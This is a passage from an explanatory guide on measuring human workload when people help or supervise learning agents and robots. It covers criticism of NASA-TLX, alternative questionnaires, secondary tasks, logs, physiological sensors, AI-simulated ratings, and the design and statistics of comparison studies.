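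*Weight watchers* (Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues, 2021) also explains a mathematical flaw in the paired comparisons. If a person's choices are consistent, the weights can only be 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 in some order, as in the example. The top scale then gets a third of the total weight and the bottom one drops out, even if the person thinks all six matter almost equally. To give two scales the same weight, a person has to contradict themselves in the 15 choices.

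Virtanen and colleagues suggest alternatives such as the Swing method, in which the operator gives the most important scale 100 points and each of the others up to 100. Suppose the operator gives 100 points each to mental and temporal demand, 60 to effort, 40 each to performance and frustration, and 10 to physical demand. The weighted score is then 55 instead of 57, and the operator has been able to rate mental and temporal demand as equally important.

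Most researchers skip the weights and use the raw score. Hart found 29 studies that compared the raw and weighted scores. The raw score was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, so she concluded that "you can take your pick". Virtanen and colleagues object that a raw score makes sense only if the six aspects are about equally important. The aspects are hardly equal in importance for someone who helps an agent by pressing keys.

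Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, also defend the weights, arguing that the raw score loses information about what loaded each person. They asked people to rate a task with NASA-TLX, and then to use NASA-TLX again to rate the experience of filling it in. The version with all 15 pairs took a median of 156 seconds, compared with 81 for the raw version, and median frustration was 70 compared with 40. Among people who did the pairs, the average weighted score was 65 and the average raw score was 52. But only seven people completed the long version, and a higher score isn't necessarily more accurate. People tend to pick the scales they gave high ratings, as Hart and Staveland noticed for temporal demand and frustration, so weighted scores will usually be higher than raw ones.

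In *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions*, Mansikka and Virtanen (2026) found the same pattern in a much larger set of data, questionnaires from 716 simulator missions by 20 pilots. The raw score averaged 43.2 and the weighted score 47.0. They also looked for scales to leave out. Physical demand averaged only 14 and added almost nothing, and an average of the other five scales ranked the missions almost exactly as the full raw score did (correlation 0.98). With only mental demand, temporal demand and frustration, the correlation was 0.83.

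Such figures make the short versions look better than they are, because the ratings in the short average also make up half or more of the total it is compared with. The choice of frustration as the third scale is also doubtful. In the paper's text, mental demand and effort have the highest ratings, but in its table frustration is highest and effort is second lowest, so the two labels may have been swapped. Leaving out physical demand is reasonable for an operator at a keyboard, but the new average cannot be compared with published raw scores.

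### Why a designer should look at single scales

Suppose a new interface pauses the robot arm while the operator plans a correction. Temporal demand falls from 55 to 25 and nothing else changes. The raw score falls only from 45 to 40, because it is the mean of six scales. Now suppose the operator also uses the pause to consider more options, so mental demand rises by 20 and frustration by 10. The raw score returns to 45. A designer who looks only at the raw score would conclude that the pause made no difference, even though it reduced temporal demand and increased mental demand and frustration.

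Hart considers this diagnostic value one of the questionnaire's lasting strengths, and at least 40 of the studies in her survey analysed the individual scales instead of the total. Babaei and colleagues are less convinced, because a designer who learns that frustration is high still doesn't know what to change. Their complaint is fair for frustration, which can have almost any cause, but it applies less to temporal demand, since a designer can slow the agent down, allow more time or reduce the number of requests.

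A researcher who tests all six NASA-TLX scales separately at the usual 5% threshold has roughly a one in four chance of at least one false alarm, if the scales are independent. It is better to decide beforehand which scales the change should affect. A rating of mental demand also does not measure mental workload as a whole, though Babaei and colleagues found two papers that used it that way.

### How high is high

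A score of 45 is hard to interpret without other scores to compare it with. Grier (2016) tried to provide a basis for comparison in *How High is High?* by collecting published scores. According to Babaei and colleagues, the collection covers 1,173 scores from 237 papers, ranging from 6 to 89. Hertzum later reviewed 556 papers and found an average of 42. Hertzum also reviewed 87 healthcare studies and found that nurses reported a much higher workload than physicians. The table lists these results alongside two kinds of supervision and control.

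| Activity | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Waiting, with nothing to do (two samples) | 12 and 15 |
| Physicians | 40 |
| All kinds of task, 556 papers | 42 |
| Simulated fighter missions | 43 raw, 47 weighted |
| Clinicians working with real patients | 49 |
| Supervising a Spot robot outdoors | 40 to 52, depending on the alerts |
| Nurses | 63 |

Even people who were only waiting scored above zero. Grier took this as a sign that workload includes more than the demands of the task.

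These values show whether a score is unusual, but not whether it is harmful. Hart discussed a "redline", a score above which workload is too high, but in 2006 she thought the field was a long way from finding one that held across tasks. She hoped a large review of existing studies might help. Grier and Hertzum have since done such reviews, but these describe which scores are common, and a common workload may still be too high to keep up for a whole shift. MeasuringU, a user experience research firm, also notes that the questionnaire has no agreed benchmarks.

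A builder can use pilot sessions to look for a workload limit specific to the task and interface. Operators could help one, two and then three agents, filling in the questionnaire after each session. If they miss many more problems once temporal demand passes 65, that score is a useful warning level for that task and interface, but it would be unwise to apply it to any other.

Scores are hard to compare between papers even when the tasks are alike. In the robot sheepdog experiment, direct steering scored 11.87 on a 21-point scale. This converts to 54 out of 100 if the lowest mark counts as 1, and 59 if it counts as 0. Hart and Staveland found that people gave ratings 7 points higher on a computer than on paper, a bigger gap than the one between the two kinds of alert in the Spot study. The ranking of the tasks was nearly the same on paper and on screen, so the medium doesn't matter much as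 long as everyone in a study uses the same one.

Taylor found that the response format and the rounding of answers also changed the distribution of ratings, and that the format might affect which results are significant. *Design Matters* (2025), a conference paper, warns that researchers have no standard for either. Some researchers also reword the questions, as in a study of drones at an airport.

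Comparing scores by percentage can also mislead. Babaei and colleagues cite work by Estes suggesting that ratings follow an S-shaped curve as workload rises, so equal steps on the scale don't represent equal steps in workload. A score of 60 indicates a higher workload than a score of 30, but not necessarily twice as high.

### Does the questionnaire respond to a harder task?

The critics' most direct evidence comes from Babaei and colleagues, who found 270 papers from 2011 to 2020 that measured mental workload at CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction. All but two used NASA-TLX. In a random sample of 75 of these papers, they counted 22 different terms for what the questionnaire was supposed to measure, including "task difficulty" and "cognitive load". Fourteen papers had altered the scales, and only five mentioned whether people answered on paper or on a screen.

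An online experiment then tested the questionnaire with 98 people, who typed sentences using only the space bar. Groups of letters lit up in turn, and the person pressed the bar when the right group was lit. The highlight moved once a second for one set of people and twice a second for the other. Everyone did the typing task twice and filled in the raw NASA-TLX and the Multiple Resources Questionnaire (MRQ) each time.

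If both questionnaires measure mental workload, people who score high on one should score high on the other, but the correlation was only 0.23. Neither questionnaire detected the change in speed. The fast version should have scored higher on NASA-TLX, but its average was 48, compared with 52 for the slow version, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.19). Babaei and colleagues conclude that both questionnaires have doubtful validity for tasks like this.

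The result is less damaging than it looks, because people using the fast version may not have felt much more loaded. Babaei and colleagues considered that version harder because people needed 11.8 highlights per character, compared with 5.6 for the slow one. But the highlights also came twice as fast, so people lost hardly any time by missing more of them. By the researchers' formula, these averages give typing speeds of about 2.0 words a minute for the fast version and 2.1 for the slow one. One would still expect people to feel more rushed with the fast version, but the comparison used only the total score.

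The experiment also gave people no other version of the task to compare theirs with, as Babaei and colleagues acknowledge. Hart and Staveland had warned that people rate a task against similar experiences, and recommended showing them examples or a reference task first. Someone who has typed only at the fast speed cannot know that a slower one exists. The low correlation between the questionnaires can also be explained without a fault in either one. The MRQ asks which senses and mental processes a task uses, and typing with one key uses much the same ones however rushed the person is.

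NASA-TLX gives better results in studies where every participant tries every version. In Hart and Staveland's supervisory control task, average scores ranged from 47 for the easiest version to 73 for the hardest. In the Spot study, the score was 12 points lower in missions with learned alerts than in missions with no alerts. Some comparisons still show no clear difference; in the sheepdog experiment, for example, the harder flock did not significantly change the workload score. Hart admits that in a case like this it is almost impossible to tell whether the questionnaire failed to detect a real difference in workload or there was none.

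### Does the total mean anything?

Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023), in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, found no justification for combining the six scales into one score, with or without weights. This objection would apply even if the questionnaire were perfectly sensitive. One person's ratings on a scale are usually only ordinal: 60 is more than 50, but the size of the gap has no fixed meaning. For a group, researchers can usually treat each scale as interval, so that equal gaps count as equal and averages across people make sense.

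Suppose interface A gets 60 for mental demand and 30 for frustration, and interface B gets 40 and 46. The averages are 45 and 43, so A seems to impose the higher workload. But this assumes that a point of frustration is worth as much as a point of mental demand. If it is worth twice as much, the weighted averages are 40 for A and 44 for B, and the order is reversed. The researcher can't determine from the ratings which weighting is right. The 15 paired choices don't help, because they record how often a person picked a scale, not how much a point on it is worth.

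If interface B scores lower than interface A on every scale, it also has the lower total, however the scales are weighted, as long as each has some weight. The total can then fairly show which interface was easier overall, but not how much easier. If B has lower temporal demand but higher mental demand, the designer has to decide whether less time pressure is worth more thinking, and an average hides that decision.

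Hart defends the total by arguing that the scales often correlate because they all measure "some aspect of the same underlying entity". Hertzum (2022), in *Associations among workload dimensions, performance, and situational characteristics*, reviewed 384 papers and also found that the scales are associated with one another. Helton, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *The National Aviation and Space Agency Task Load Index (NASA-TLX)*, cite earlier statistical analyses that suggest otherwise, and suspect that the frustration and performance questions don't fit with the rest. They replaced these with questions about emotional demand and the demand of monitoring one's own performance. Both observations can be true, since scales that rise and fall together in most studies can still diverge in the one that a designer cares about.

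### Workload, or only difficulty?

The ratings may also reflect how difficult a task seemed rather than the workload the person experienced. McKendrick and Cherry (2018), whom Babaei and colleagues list among the questionnaire's critics, examine this question. Hart and Staveland's data give the concern some support. Ratings of task difficulty alone accounted for 69% of the variation in overall workload, and the mental demand scale, on which people rate whether the task was easy or demanding, simple or complex, was developed from the difficulty scale.

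The effort question comes closer to measuring the burden on the person, since it is about how hard they had to work. But people don't separate effort from mental demand very sharply, and the two ratings correlated at 0.76 in Hart and Staveland's follow-up study.

### A useful number without an agreed meaning

Perhaps a questionnaire can be useful even if nobody knows exactly what it measures. A bank can use a credit score as long as it predicts who will repay, even though the score doesn't correspond to any one thing inside a borrower. De Winter (2014), in *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX*, argues that workload is a concept of this kind. On this operational reading, a workload score has to predict something that matters, but it doesn't have to correspond to something real in the operator's head.

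The same paper attributes NASA-TLX's dominance to a "Matthew effect", in which researchers choose a popular questionnaire because others have chosen it, and finds no sign that anyone has steadily improved it. The total score also often fails the test that the operational reading sets. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019), in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, compared NASA-TLX ratings with ten measures of performance on demanding tasks, such as watching for rare signals and supervising a ground robot. People with a higher total did significantly worse on only four of the ten measures, while people who rated their own performance as poor had done worse on seven. A builder who wants to know how well an operator performed should still measure that directly.

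Matthews and colleagues nevertheless think that workload ratings have proved useful, such as for detecting dangerous levels of demand and comparing interfaces. The total NASA-TLX score can fail to predict who performs best and still be useful for comparing interfaces. For example, if one operator always gives higher ratings than another, their ratings are hard to compare with each other, but the difference cancels out when each operator rates both interfaces. Separately, ratings often disagree with physiological measures.

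Despite this criticism, NASA-TLX is still fairly reliable for comparing versions of the same task when the same people rate each version on the same form and the researcher chooses in advance which scales to compare. A builder can then reasonably conclude that operators felt less rushed with one version. It is much harder to defend a claim that an interface is acceptable because it scored below 50, that it cut workload by 20%, or that it beats an interface from another paper. Finding no difference is also weak evidence that the workload is the same, particularly in a small study or one where each person saw only one version.

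### Other questionnaires

The Subjective Workload Assessment Technique, or SWAT, has only three scales: time load, mental effort and psychological stress. People rate each as low, medium or high. Before the study, they sort 27 cards, one for every combination of the three ratings, from the lowest workload to the highest. A statistical procedure turns this order into a scale from 0 to 100. This addresses the objection about adding up unlike things, because the person's own ranking determines how the three combine. But sorting 27 cards is tedious, and three levels are too coarse to detect small changes. The procedure also assumes that the three scales are independent, whereas Hart and Staveland, who developed the rival NASA-TLX, found correlations of at least 0.65 between time pressure and mental effort in all their experiments.

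The MRQ has 17 questions about particular senses and mental processes, such as recognising spoken words, judging positions by eye and holding information in short-term memory. People rate how much they use each from 0 to 4. The MRQ draws on the theory that two tasks interfere more when they need the same mental resource, so it could help a designer choose between a sound and a light for an alert. If operators already rate their use of vision as extreme, a sound is the better choice. However, the MRQ can't replace the temporal demand scale, because its one question about time is about judging intervals and the timing of events, not feeling rushed.

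The HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for human-robot interaction, includes a workload questionnaire specifically for people who work with robots. According to its entry, *Human Robot Interaction Workload Measurement (HRI-WM)* (2025), the developer reported no test of reliability or validity, and the link to the questionnaire no longer works. The database's entry *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* shows only 38% of the recommended steps in developing a scale as completed for the original NASA-TLX manual. It lists no reliability test, though Hart and Staveland reported one in their later chapter.

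A single question is quicker than any of these. MeasuringU compared the full NASA-TLX with its own question about how easy a task was. The scores were strongly correlated (−0.89, negative because one measures ease and the other load), but the comparison had only ten participants. Hart and Staveland found that single ratings of overall workload varied more between people than a weighted combination of scales did. A single rating also can't separate mental from temporal demand.

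The Instantaneous Self-Assessment, which Babaei and colleagues describe, is a single workload question short enough to ask several times during a task. A NASA-TLX rating at the end of an hour mixes the average workload, the worst moment and whatever the person still remembers. An operator who watches a robot quietly for 55 minutes and then deals with three failures in the last five minutes might give the same final rating as one who was moderately busy throughout. Asking every ten minutes is more likely to show the difference, although each question also interrupts the operator.

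## Measuring workload from behaviour and the body

Matthews and colleagues point out that surprises can distort a rating given at the end of a session, and that such ratings may be least accurate when a lot has happened. More frequent ratings show changes in workload that a single overall figure misses. In *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation*, Singh, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) had 19 people do four jobs at once in a simulator: tracking a target, watching gauges, balancing fuel tanks and answering radio calls. Software could take over one job at a time. Each session switched between light, normal and heavy load, and participants rated their effort from 1 to 5 every 7.5 minutes. With software trained by reinforcement learning, the average rating was 1.3 under light load, 2.2 under normal load and 3.2 under heavy load. The average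 for the whole session was 2.4, close to the average for normal load, although three of the seven periods had heavy load.

Researchers can ask people to rate their workload even more often. In *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* (2025), people doing a supervision task rated several kinds of load, such as visual and auditory, aloud three times in each condition. But people can't report load that they don't notice. Cain observes in *A Review of the Mental Workload Literature* that monitoring may seem to involve little workload even though staying attentive is hard. Matthews and colleagues describe a driving simulator in which people rated their effort lower when the lanes were wider, although they drove considerably faster.

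### Giving the operator a second task

If helping an agent takes up most of a person's attention, little is left for anything else. An experimenter can measure what is left with a secondary task, such as pressing a button whenever a beep sounds:

1. The operator responds to the beeps alone, which gives a baseline.
2. The operator helps the agent alone, so that the experimenter knows how good the help normally is.
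3. The operator does both, with instructions to put the agent first.
4. The experimenter compares the responses to the beeps with the baseline. A bigger drop means that the agent took more attention, provided the help was as good as it was without the beeps.

This invented example has two interfaces and 100 beeps in each condition. A beep counts as missed if the operator doesn't respond within two seconds.

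| | Beeps alone | With interface A | With interface B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reaction time, answered beeps only | 300 ms | 480 ms | 540 ms |
| Missed beeps | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| Average if each miss counts as 2,000 ms | 300 ms | 784 ms | 598 ms |

Interface A seems to take more attention than B when missed beeps are included, since it adds 484 ms to the operator's reaction time and B adds 298. Without the misses, A adds only 180 ms and B adds 240, but the operator missed a fifth of the beeps with A. The exact penalty for a miss hardly matters, because A comes out worse whenever a miss counts for more than 840 ms. These delays can't be converted into a percentage of attention, because nobody knows what delay would correspond to the operator's full attention.

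A slow response can also mean the operator's hands were busy. Matthews and colleagues give the example of drivers who react more slowly to beeps on curves, perhaps because the curve takes more thought or because they are turning the wheel. In Koppol's landing task, people likewise reacted more slowly when they were flying. Reaction times to beeps may also underestimate the load of watching a robot, because listening interferes less with watching than a second visual task would.

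*Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping* (Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2019) used a more realistic second task with a real learning robot. Twelve people taught the robot to sort cups by colour, and in between they copied lists of words by hand at a desk facing away from it. Everyone tried three arrangements. In one, they decided when to go over and rate the robot's actions as good or bad. In another, the robot called them at fixed intervals. In the third, it called them only when no action in its current situation had received more good ratings than bad, and never twice in quick succession.

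| | Person decides | Fixed intervals | Robot calls when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions rated, out of 12 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Words copied | 77 | 120 | 136 |
| Annoyance, from 1 to 4 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The three arrangements differed significantly in words copied and actions rated, but not in annoyance. The word counts therefore showed a loss of work that the annoyance question missed. The loss probably came more from time than from mental demand. People who decided for themselves copied about 21 fewer words for each extra action they rated than people whose robot called when unsure. Each action took over a minute, plus the walk to the robot and back, so time away from the desk could account for most of the loss. The robot learned about equally well in all three arrangements, though 12 actions is too few to show much.

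A second task can change the help an operator gives as well as measure the workload. An operator who is listening for beeps may rate fewer actions, press the key later, or settle for the first answer that seems reasonable. These lapses affect the agent's training data, so the agent may learn less and then need more help, which would add to the workload. An experimenter can check for this by running some sessions without the second task and comparing the number, timing and accuracy of the ratings. It is also safer to use a separate copy of the agent for the sessions with beeps and discard it afterwards.

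### What the interface already records

Most interfaces can log what the operator does without interrupting them, but every change in the log has more than one possible cause.

| Record | Possible sign of high workload | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Response delay | The operator takes longer to answer a request | The decision is a close one, or the operator didn't see the request |
| Idle time | The operator does nothing while the agent needs help | The operator is planning, or has decided to let the agent try |
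| Time in control | Takeovers get longer | The agent is reaching harder situations |
| Errors in advice | More of the advice is wrong or late | The operator has misunderstood the task |

Response delay is especially hard to interpret when the operator compares two clips, because hesitation may only mean a close call. *Preference Learning with Response Time* and *ResponseRank* (2025) both draw on a model from psychology in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. In a simple version of the model, with the noise fixed at 1,

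average decision time = (a / v) × tanh(a × v)

where a is the threshold and v is how strongly the evidence favours one clip. With a threshold of 1, an easy pair (v = 2) takes 0.48 units of time and a close pair (v = 0.5) takes 0.92. The operator takes almost twice as long, although neither the pace nor the number of decisions has changed.

Time pressure can have the opposite effect. If a hurried operator lowers the threshold to 0.5, the close pair takes only 0.24 units, and the chance of picking the better clip falls from 73% to 62%. A shorter response delay can therefore mean higher temporal demand. A builder can tell these cases apart by showing the same few pairs at different points in a session and looking at speed and consistency together.

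Error rates can mislead in a similar way. In *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking*, Sale, Stolar and colleagues (2026) gave 72 people much the same four tasks as Singh's participants. As the load increased, people became worse at tracking the target and managing fuel but more accurate at answering radio calls. Their reaction times rose throughout, and so did their NASA-TLX ratings. Errors in the radio task alone would have suggested that the heavier load was easier.

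A study of remote control published in September 2026 looked at idle time. Lin, Chen and Huang (2026), in *Understanding Whole-Body Robot Teleoperation Strategies Under Diverse Task Objectives and Constraints*, had 18 people, most of them new to robots, control a two-armed household robot through a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers. The robot's head and arms followed the person's movements, while touchpads raised its body and drove its wheels. After up to 30 minutes of training, participants did four tasks in random order:

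- tidying away objects, with no special constraint,
- delivering two medicine bottles within five minutes,
- pouring small blocks, which stood in for water, without spilling them, and
- putting laundry in a basket while chatting with the experimenter.

The researchers measured the share of each task that the person spent without activating any part of the robot. This share was significantly larger in the laundry task than in any other (p < 0.001), and participants also rated the laundry task highest for mental demand (p < 0.01). With a deadline, people instead spent more time moving several parts of the robot at once, and when they had to avoid spills, they moved their hands more slowly.

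People plausibly let go of the controls because they had too much to think about. But laundry was also a different job from the others, and some people may have paused out of politeness while they answered a question. A clearer test would have everyone do the laundry both with and without the conversation. Lin and colleagues also don't report whether the people who paused most found the task most demanding. They analysed only the mental demand scale, so we can't tell whether the five-minute limit made people feel rushed.

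A helper's idle time is often a good sign, because it means the learning agent doesn't need help. A log is more useful if it counts only the idle seconds when the agent was stuck or waiting for an answer.

### What the body shows

Body sensors can track workload from moment to moment. *A Survey on Measuring Cognitive Workload in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Karolus and colleagues, 2023) found that most researchers in that field have relied on questionnaires given after the task, and that later work added sensors to see how workload varies during it. The table lists the main signals.

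| Signal | What the sensor picks up | Usual change under high load | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil size | Width of the pupil, from an eye-tracking camera | The pupil widens | Room lighting and screen brightness |
| Heart-rate variability | How much the time between heartbeats varies | The heartbeat becomes more regular | Movement, breathing, fitness and emotional stress |
| Brain electrical activity (EEG) | Small voltages on the scalp | More fast "beta" activity | Muscle movement, electrical interference and differences between brains |
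| Blood oxygen in the brain (fNIRS) | Near-infrared light that passes through the forehead | More oxygen-rich blood at the front of the brain | Head movement and blood flow in the skin |

Because people differ at rest, researchers usually measure the change from a baseline. *Online Multimodal Workload Assessment in Contact-Rich Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), for example, uses the average pupil width and its standard deviation from a calibration period before each run. If someone's pupils average 3.5 mm with a standard deviation of 0.2 mm, a width of 3.9 mm is two standard deviations above the baseline. For someone with the same average but a standard deviation of 0.4 mm, it is only one. This corrects for differences between people but not for changes in light. When a robot drives out of a dark tunnel, the operator's screen gets brighter and their pupils shrink, however hard they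 are thinking.

A low blood-oxygen reading is also ambiguous, because it could come from an operator who has little to do or from one who has stopped keeping up. *A 3DGS-Driven Dynamic Viewpoint and Vibrotactile Framework for Subsea Teleoperation* (2026), which is about controlling underwater robots remotely, describes "cognitive disengagement", in which an overwhelmed operator's brain activity suddenly drops. The robot's progress should usually show whether the operator is underworked or overwhelmed.

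Several studies combine signals. *Multimodal Physiological Assessment of Contact-Rich Physical Human-Robot Interaction Under Varying Environmental Conditions* (2026) uses muscle activity to measure physical load, pupil measurements for mental load and skin conductance for general arousal. Measuring physical and mental load separately makes sense when an operator corrects a robot by pushing its arm, because pushing also raises the heart rate. *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes a setup that records blink rate, facial temperature and skin conductance alongside NASA-TLX.

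Software that classifies workload from such signals is often much less accurate on people it wasn't trained on. Sale and colleagues filmed participants with a webcam and trained a program to recognise low, moderate and high load from movements of the head, eyes and mouth. The program was right 85% of the time overall, compared with 55% for one that used task performance. On people whose recordings were not in the training data, it was right only 43% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

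The movements also depended on the task. People opened their mouths more under high load, probably because they had more radio calls to answer, and they looked down more, probably towards the keyboard. A program trained on these signs might not work at all for an operator who corrects a robot without speaking.

Results with other sensors are similar. In *MultiPhysio-HRC* (2025), which recorded people working with an industrial robot, classifiers using EEG scored only 0.37 to 0.39 out of 1 when sorting new people's states into three classes. Heart, skin, muscle and breathing signals gave better results. Even these results may overstate live performance, because the researchers scaled each person's data by its highest and lowest values, which are known only after the session ends. In *OmniEEG-Bench* (2026), ten large pretrained EEG models classified workload into three levels with 24% to 36%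 accuracy, about what guessing would give.

Accuracy also differs widely between people, which an average doesn't show. In *Synheart Capacity* (2026), a program that used heart and skin signals from wearable sensors was 98% accurate for one new person and 45% for another. *ProtoGIB-Workload* (2026) gives one reason why EEG programs do badly on new people. Everyone's brain has its own pattern of connections, and a program can learn to recognise these patterns instead of the workload. The paper proposes a method that looks for patterns people share, and tests it on groups that include air traffic controllers.

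Calibrating to each person improves accuracy. With two minutes of data from each load level, Sale's program reached 50% accuracy for a given person. With more data, accuracy rose to 73% and was still improving. But calibration requires versions of the task that are known to be easy, moderate and hard, and each operator has to work through them first.

Sensors may also add little to what the log already contains. Before their experiment, Singh and colleagues used recordings from nine people to estimate which information would help the software decide when to take over a job. Task data, such as the state of the gauges, accounted for 71% of the influence on its decisions, body signals for 19%, and a separate estimate of the person's workload for 10%. They predicted that software with only the workload estimate would do slightly worse than software that acted at random. Task data had an advantage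 because the reward mostly depended on how the tasks went. Still, it is probably worth trying the log before buying sensors.

### When the measures disagree

Measures of workload often disagree. An operator's ratings may fall while their reaction times rise and their heartbeat stays the same. Matthews and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which workload ratings and the readings from five body sensors were largely unrelated. They also review four simulation studies of tasks such as running a nuclear plant and supervising unmanned vehicles. Harder versions of the tasks always raised the ratings and changed at least one bodily signal, but which signal changed depended on the task. Some harder tasks made the heartbeat less regular and lowered beta activity in the brain, the reverse of what researchers expect.

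Cain describes flight simulator experiments in which Wierwille and colleagues increased one kind of load at a time. Only 7 of 16 workload measures responded to a heavier communications load, and 7 of 14 responded when the pilots had more to perceive.

Workload measures can disagree partly because each has faults, but Matthews and colleagues doubt that better instruments would solve the problem. The measures depend on different things. A rating is the person's own judgement of how the work is going. The reaction to a beep depends on how the person chooses to divide their attention, and the heartbeat responds to exertion and emotion as well as thought. If an experimenter tells a driver to speed up, the driver may well report a higher workload while their skin conductance falls. Matthews and colleagues see little evidence that the measures all reflect a single quantity called workload.

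As with NASA-TLX ratings, a measure is useful if it predicts the outcome the builder cares about, so it would be a mistake to average the measures or treat one of them as the true value. Suppose operators find a new interface less demanding but react more slowly to beeps when they use it, perhaps because it is so absorbing that they stop noticing other things. The slower reactions are a serious problem if operators must also watch for alarms from a second robot. If they have only one agent to teach and the main worry is that they will give up, the ratings matter more. A pilot test can show which measure best predicts missed alarms or early quitting, and the builder should choose the measure before the main comparison.

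Measures tend to agree better when researchers follow the same person across conditions, because people differ in which signals respond most strongly. Agreement between measures with different weaknesses is much stronger evidence than any one measure alone.

### Forecasting ratings with simulated users

All of these methods need people to try the interface. Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic TLX*, tested whether an AI model can predict NASA-TLX ratings before anyone uses the interface. They gave 162 people recruited online one of three computer tasks each: answering an email, buying items on a website, or solving a mystery by questioning a chatbot. Everyone did an ordinary version of their task, a more complex one, and a poorly presented one. On the complex shopping website, for example, single items were sold out, and people had to work out that they needed a multipack. On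 the poorly presented website, product names appeared only when the pointer was over the picture.

The model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the same versions. The researchers tried four kinds of instructions, which told it to answer either as an AI or as an imagined human, and either to read the materials or to do the task first. Its ratings matched people's best when it answered as an imagined human after writing the email, clicking through the website or questioning the chatbot. With these instructions, the correlation with people's average ratings was highest in the chatbot task, at 0.83. The table shows the average of the six scales with these instructions, converted to a score out of 100.

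| Task | Rated by | Ordinary | More complex | Poorly presented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | People | 48 | 53 | 51 |
| | Model | 10 | 15 | 19 |
| Website | People | 20 | 26 | 33 |
| | Model | 20 | 31 | 25 |
| Chatbot | People | 46 | 57 | 52 |
| | Model | 17 | 23 | 22 |

The correlation of 0.83 overstates how closely the model matches people when comparing designs. Kuo and colleagues calculated it across all six scales together, so the model could score well partly by rating physical demand low for computer tasks. It rated both altered versions as harder than the ordinary one. But in the email and website tasks it ranked the two altered versions in the opposite order from people, whichever instructions it had. People's ratings of these two versions differed only slightly in the email task but clearly in the website task. Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5 also reversed the order in the email task.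 In the website task, the model's explanations never mentioned the hidden product names, which may be why it underestimated the workload of that version.

Kuo and colleagues reduced the gap in absolute scores by fitting a straight line from the model's ratings to people's. This requires human ratings, and they checked the fit on the same ratings used to make it, so it would probably be less accurate for a new task. The simulated users were also far too alike for the model to forecast how many operators would find an interface exhausting. In the ordinary email task, people's total scores varied about 14 times as much as the model's.

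The researchers present the method as a way to improve a design before testing it on people. They recommend using it to compare a design with its earlier version, and advise against using it to choose between two different changes. But every change in the experiment made the task harder, so it is unclear whether the model would detect that a change improves the design or makes no difference. None of the tasks involved keeping up with a robot, and because the model doesn't get tired, it may be a poor guide to how an operator feels after four hours.

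## Running a workload comparison and reading its results

Researchers usually measure workload to compare two ways of helping an agent. The comparison is fair only if nothing else that affects workload differs between them, and researchers can easily miss such a difference.

### The procedure, in order

Suppose a builder has a new interface for correcting a robot arm and wants to know whether operators feel less rushed with it than with the old one.

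1. State the comparison before collecting any data: the two conditions, the scales that should change, and the smallest change that would matter, such as a drop of 10 points out of 100 in temporal demand.
2. Hold everything else fixed. Both interfaces need the same tasks, the same pace and the same agent. If the agent learns during the session, restore a saved copy before the second condition, or the second interface gets a better agent.
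3. Train the participants on both interfaces until they reach a set standard. Otherwise the ratings partly measure how unfamiliar the controls are.
4. Vary the order, so that half the participants start with each interface.
5. Give the questionnaire straight after each condition, with its original wording.
6. Use a paired test if the same people tried both interfaces, and an unpaired test if different people did.
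7. Correct the significance threshold for the number of scales tested.
8. Report how many people started and how many finished, the raw scores on every scale, and effect sizes as well as p-values.

The order in which participants use the interfaces matters because people get better at a task as the session goes on, or get tired of it. Suppose practice lowers everyone's temporal demand rating by 8 points in the second condition. If everyone uses the old interface first, the new one will look 8 points better even if the two are identical. If half the participants start with each interface, practice lowers both averages by 4 points and the false difference disappears.

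This works only if practice carries over equally in both directions. Learning the old interface might give people a head start on the new one, but not the other way round. In that case, the researcher can instead compare only each person's first condition, as if they had used a single interface.

Hart describes a related problem, in which a very different experience just before a task influences how people rate it. She also warns about changing the questionnaire. Six articles in her survey added scales to the NASA-TLX, twelve removed some, and others redefined scales to suit the task. Such changes can be sensible, but they create a new questionnaire, and researchers have to show that it is valid, sensitive and reliable before using it.

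### Paired and unpaired tests

A paired test uses the change in each person's rating, while an unpaired test compares two sets of ratings without regard to who gave them. In this invented example, six people rate temporal demand for both interfaces.

| Participant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old interface | 30 | 45 | 50 | 60 | 75 | 85 |
| New interface | 20 | 40 | 35 | 50 | 60 | 75 |
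| Change | −10 | −5 | −15 | −10 | −15 | −10 |

Ratings vary far more between people than between interfaces, but all six people gave the new interface a lower workload rating. If the interfaces were equally demanding, each person's rating would be as likely to go up as down, and the chance of all six moving in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common paired test, gives the same p-value.

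The Mann-Whitney U test, which is unpaired, gives a p-value of about 0.4 for the same ratings. It compares every old rating with every new one, which makes 36 comparisons, and counts how often the old one is higher, with ties counting as half. The count, U, is 23.5 here. It also gives an effect size, the rank-biserial correlation:

r = 2U / (n₁ × n₂) − 1

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of ratings in the two conditions. In the example, r is 0.31. It would be 0 if neither interface tended to get higher ratings, and 1 if every old rating were higher than every new one.

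Holm's correction guards against the extra false positives that come from testing several scales. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With m tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/m to be significant, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. The researcher stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold, and treats that result and all the remaining ones as not significant.

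### How many people to recruit

For a paired comparison, a good approximation is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (s / Δ)² + z₁² / 2

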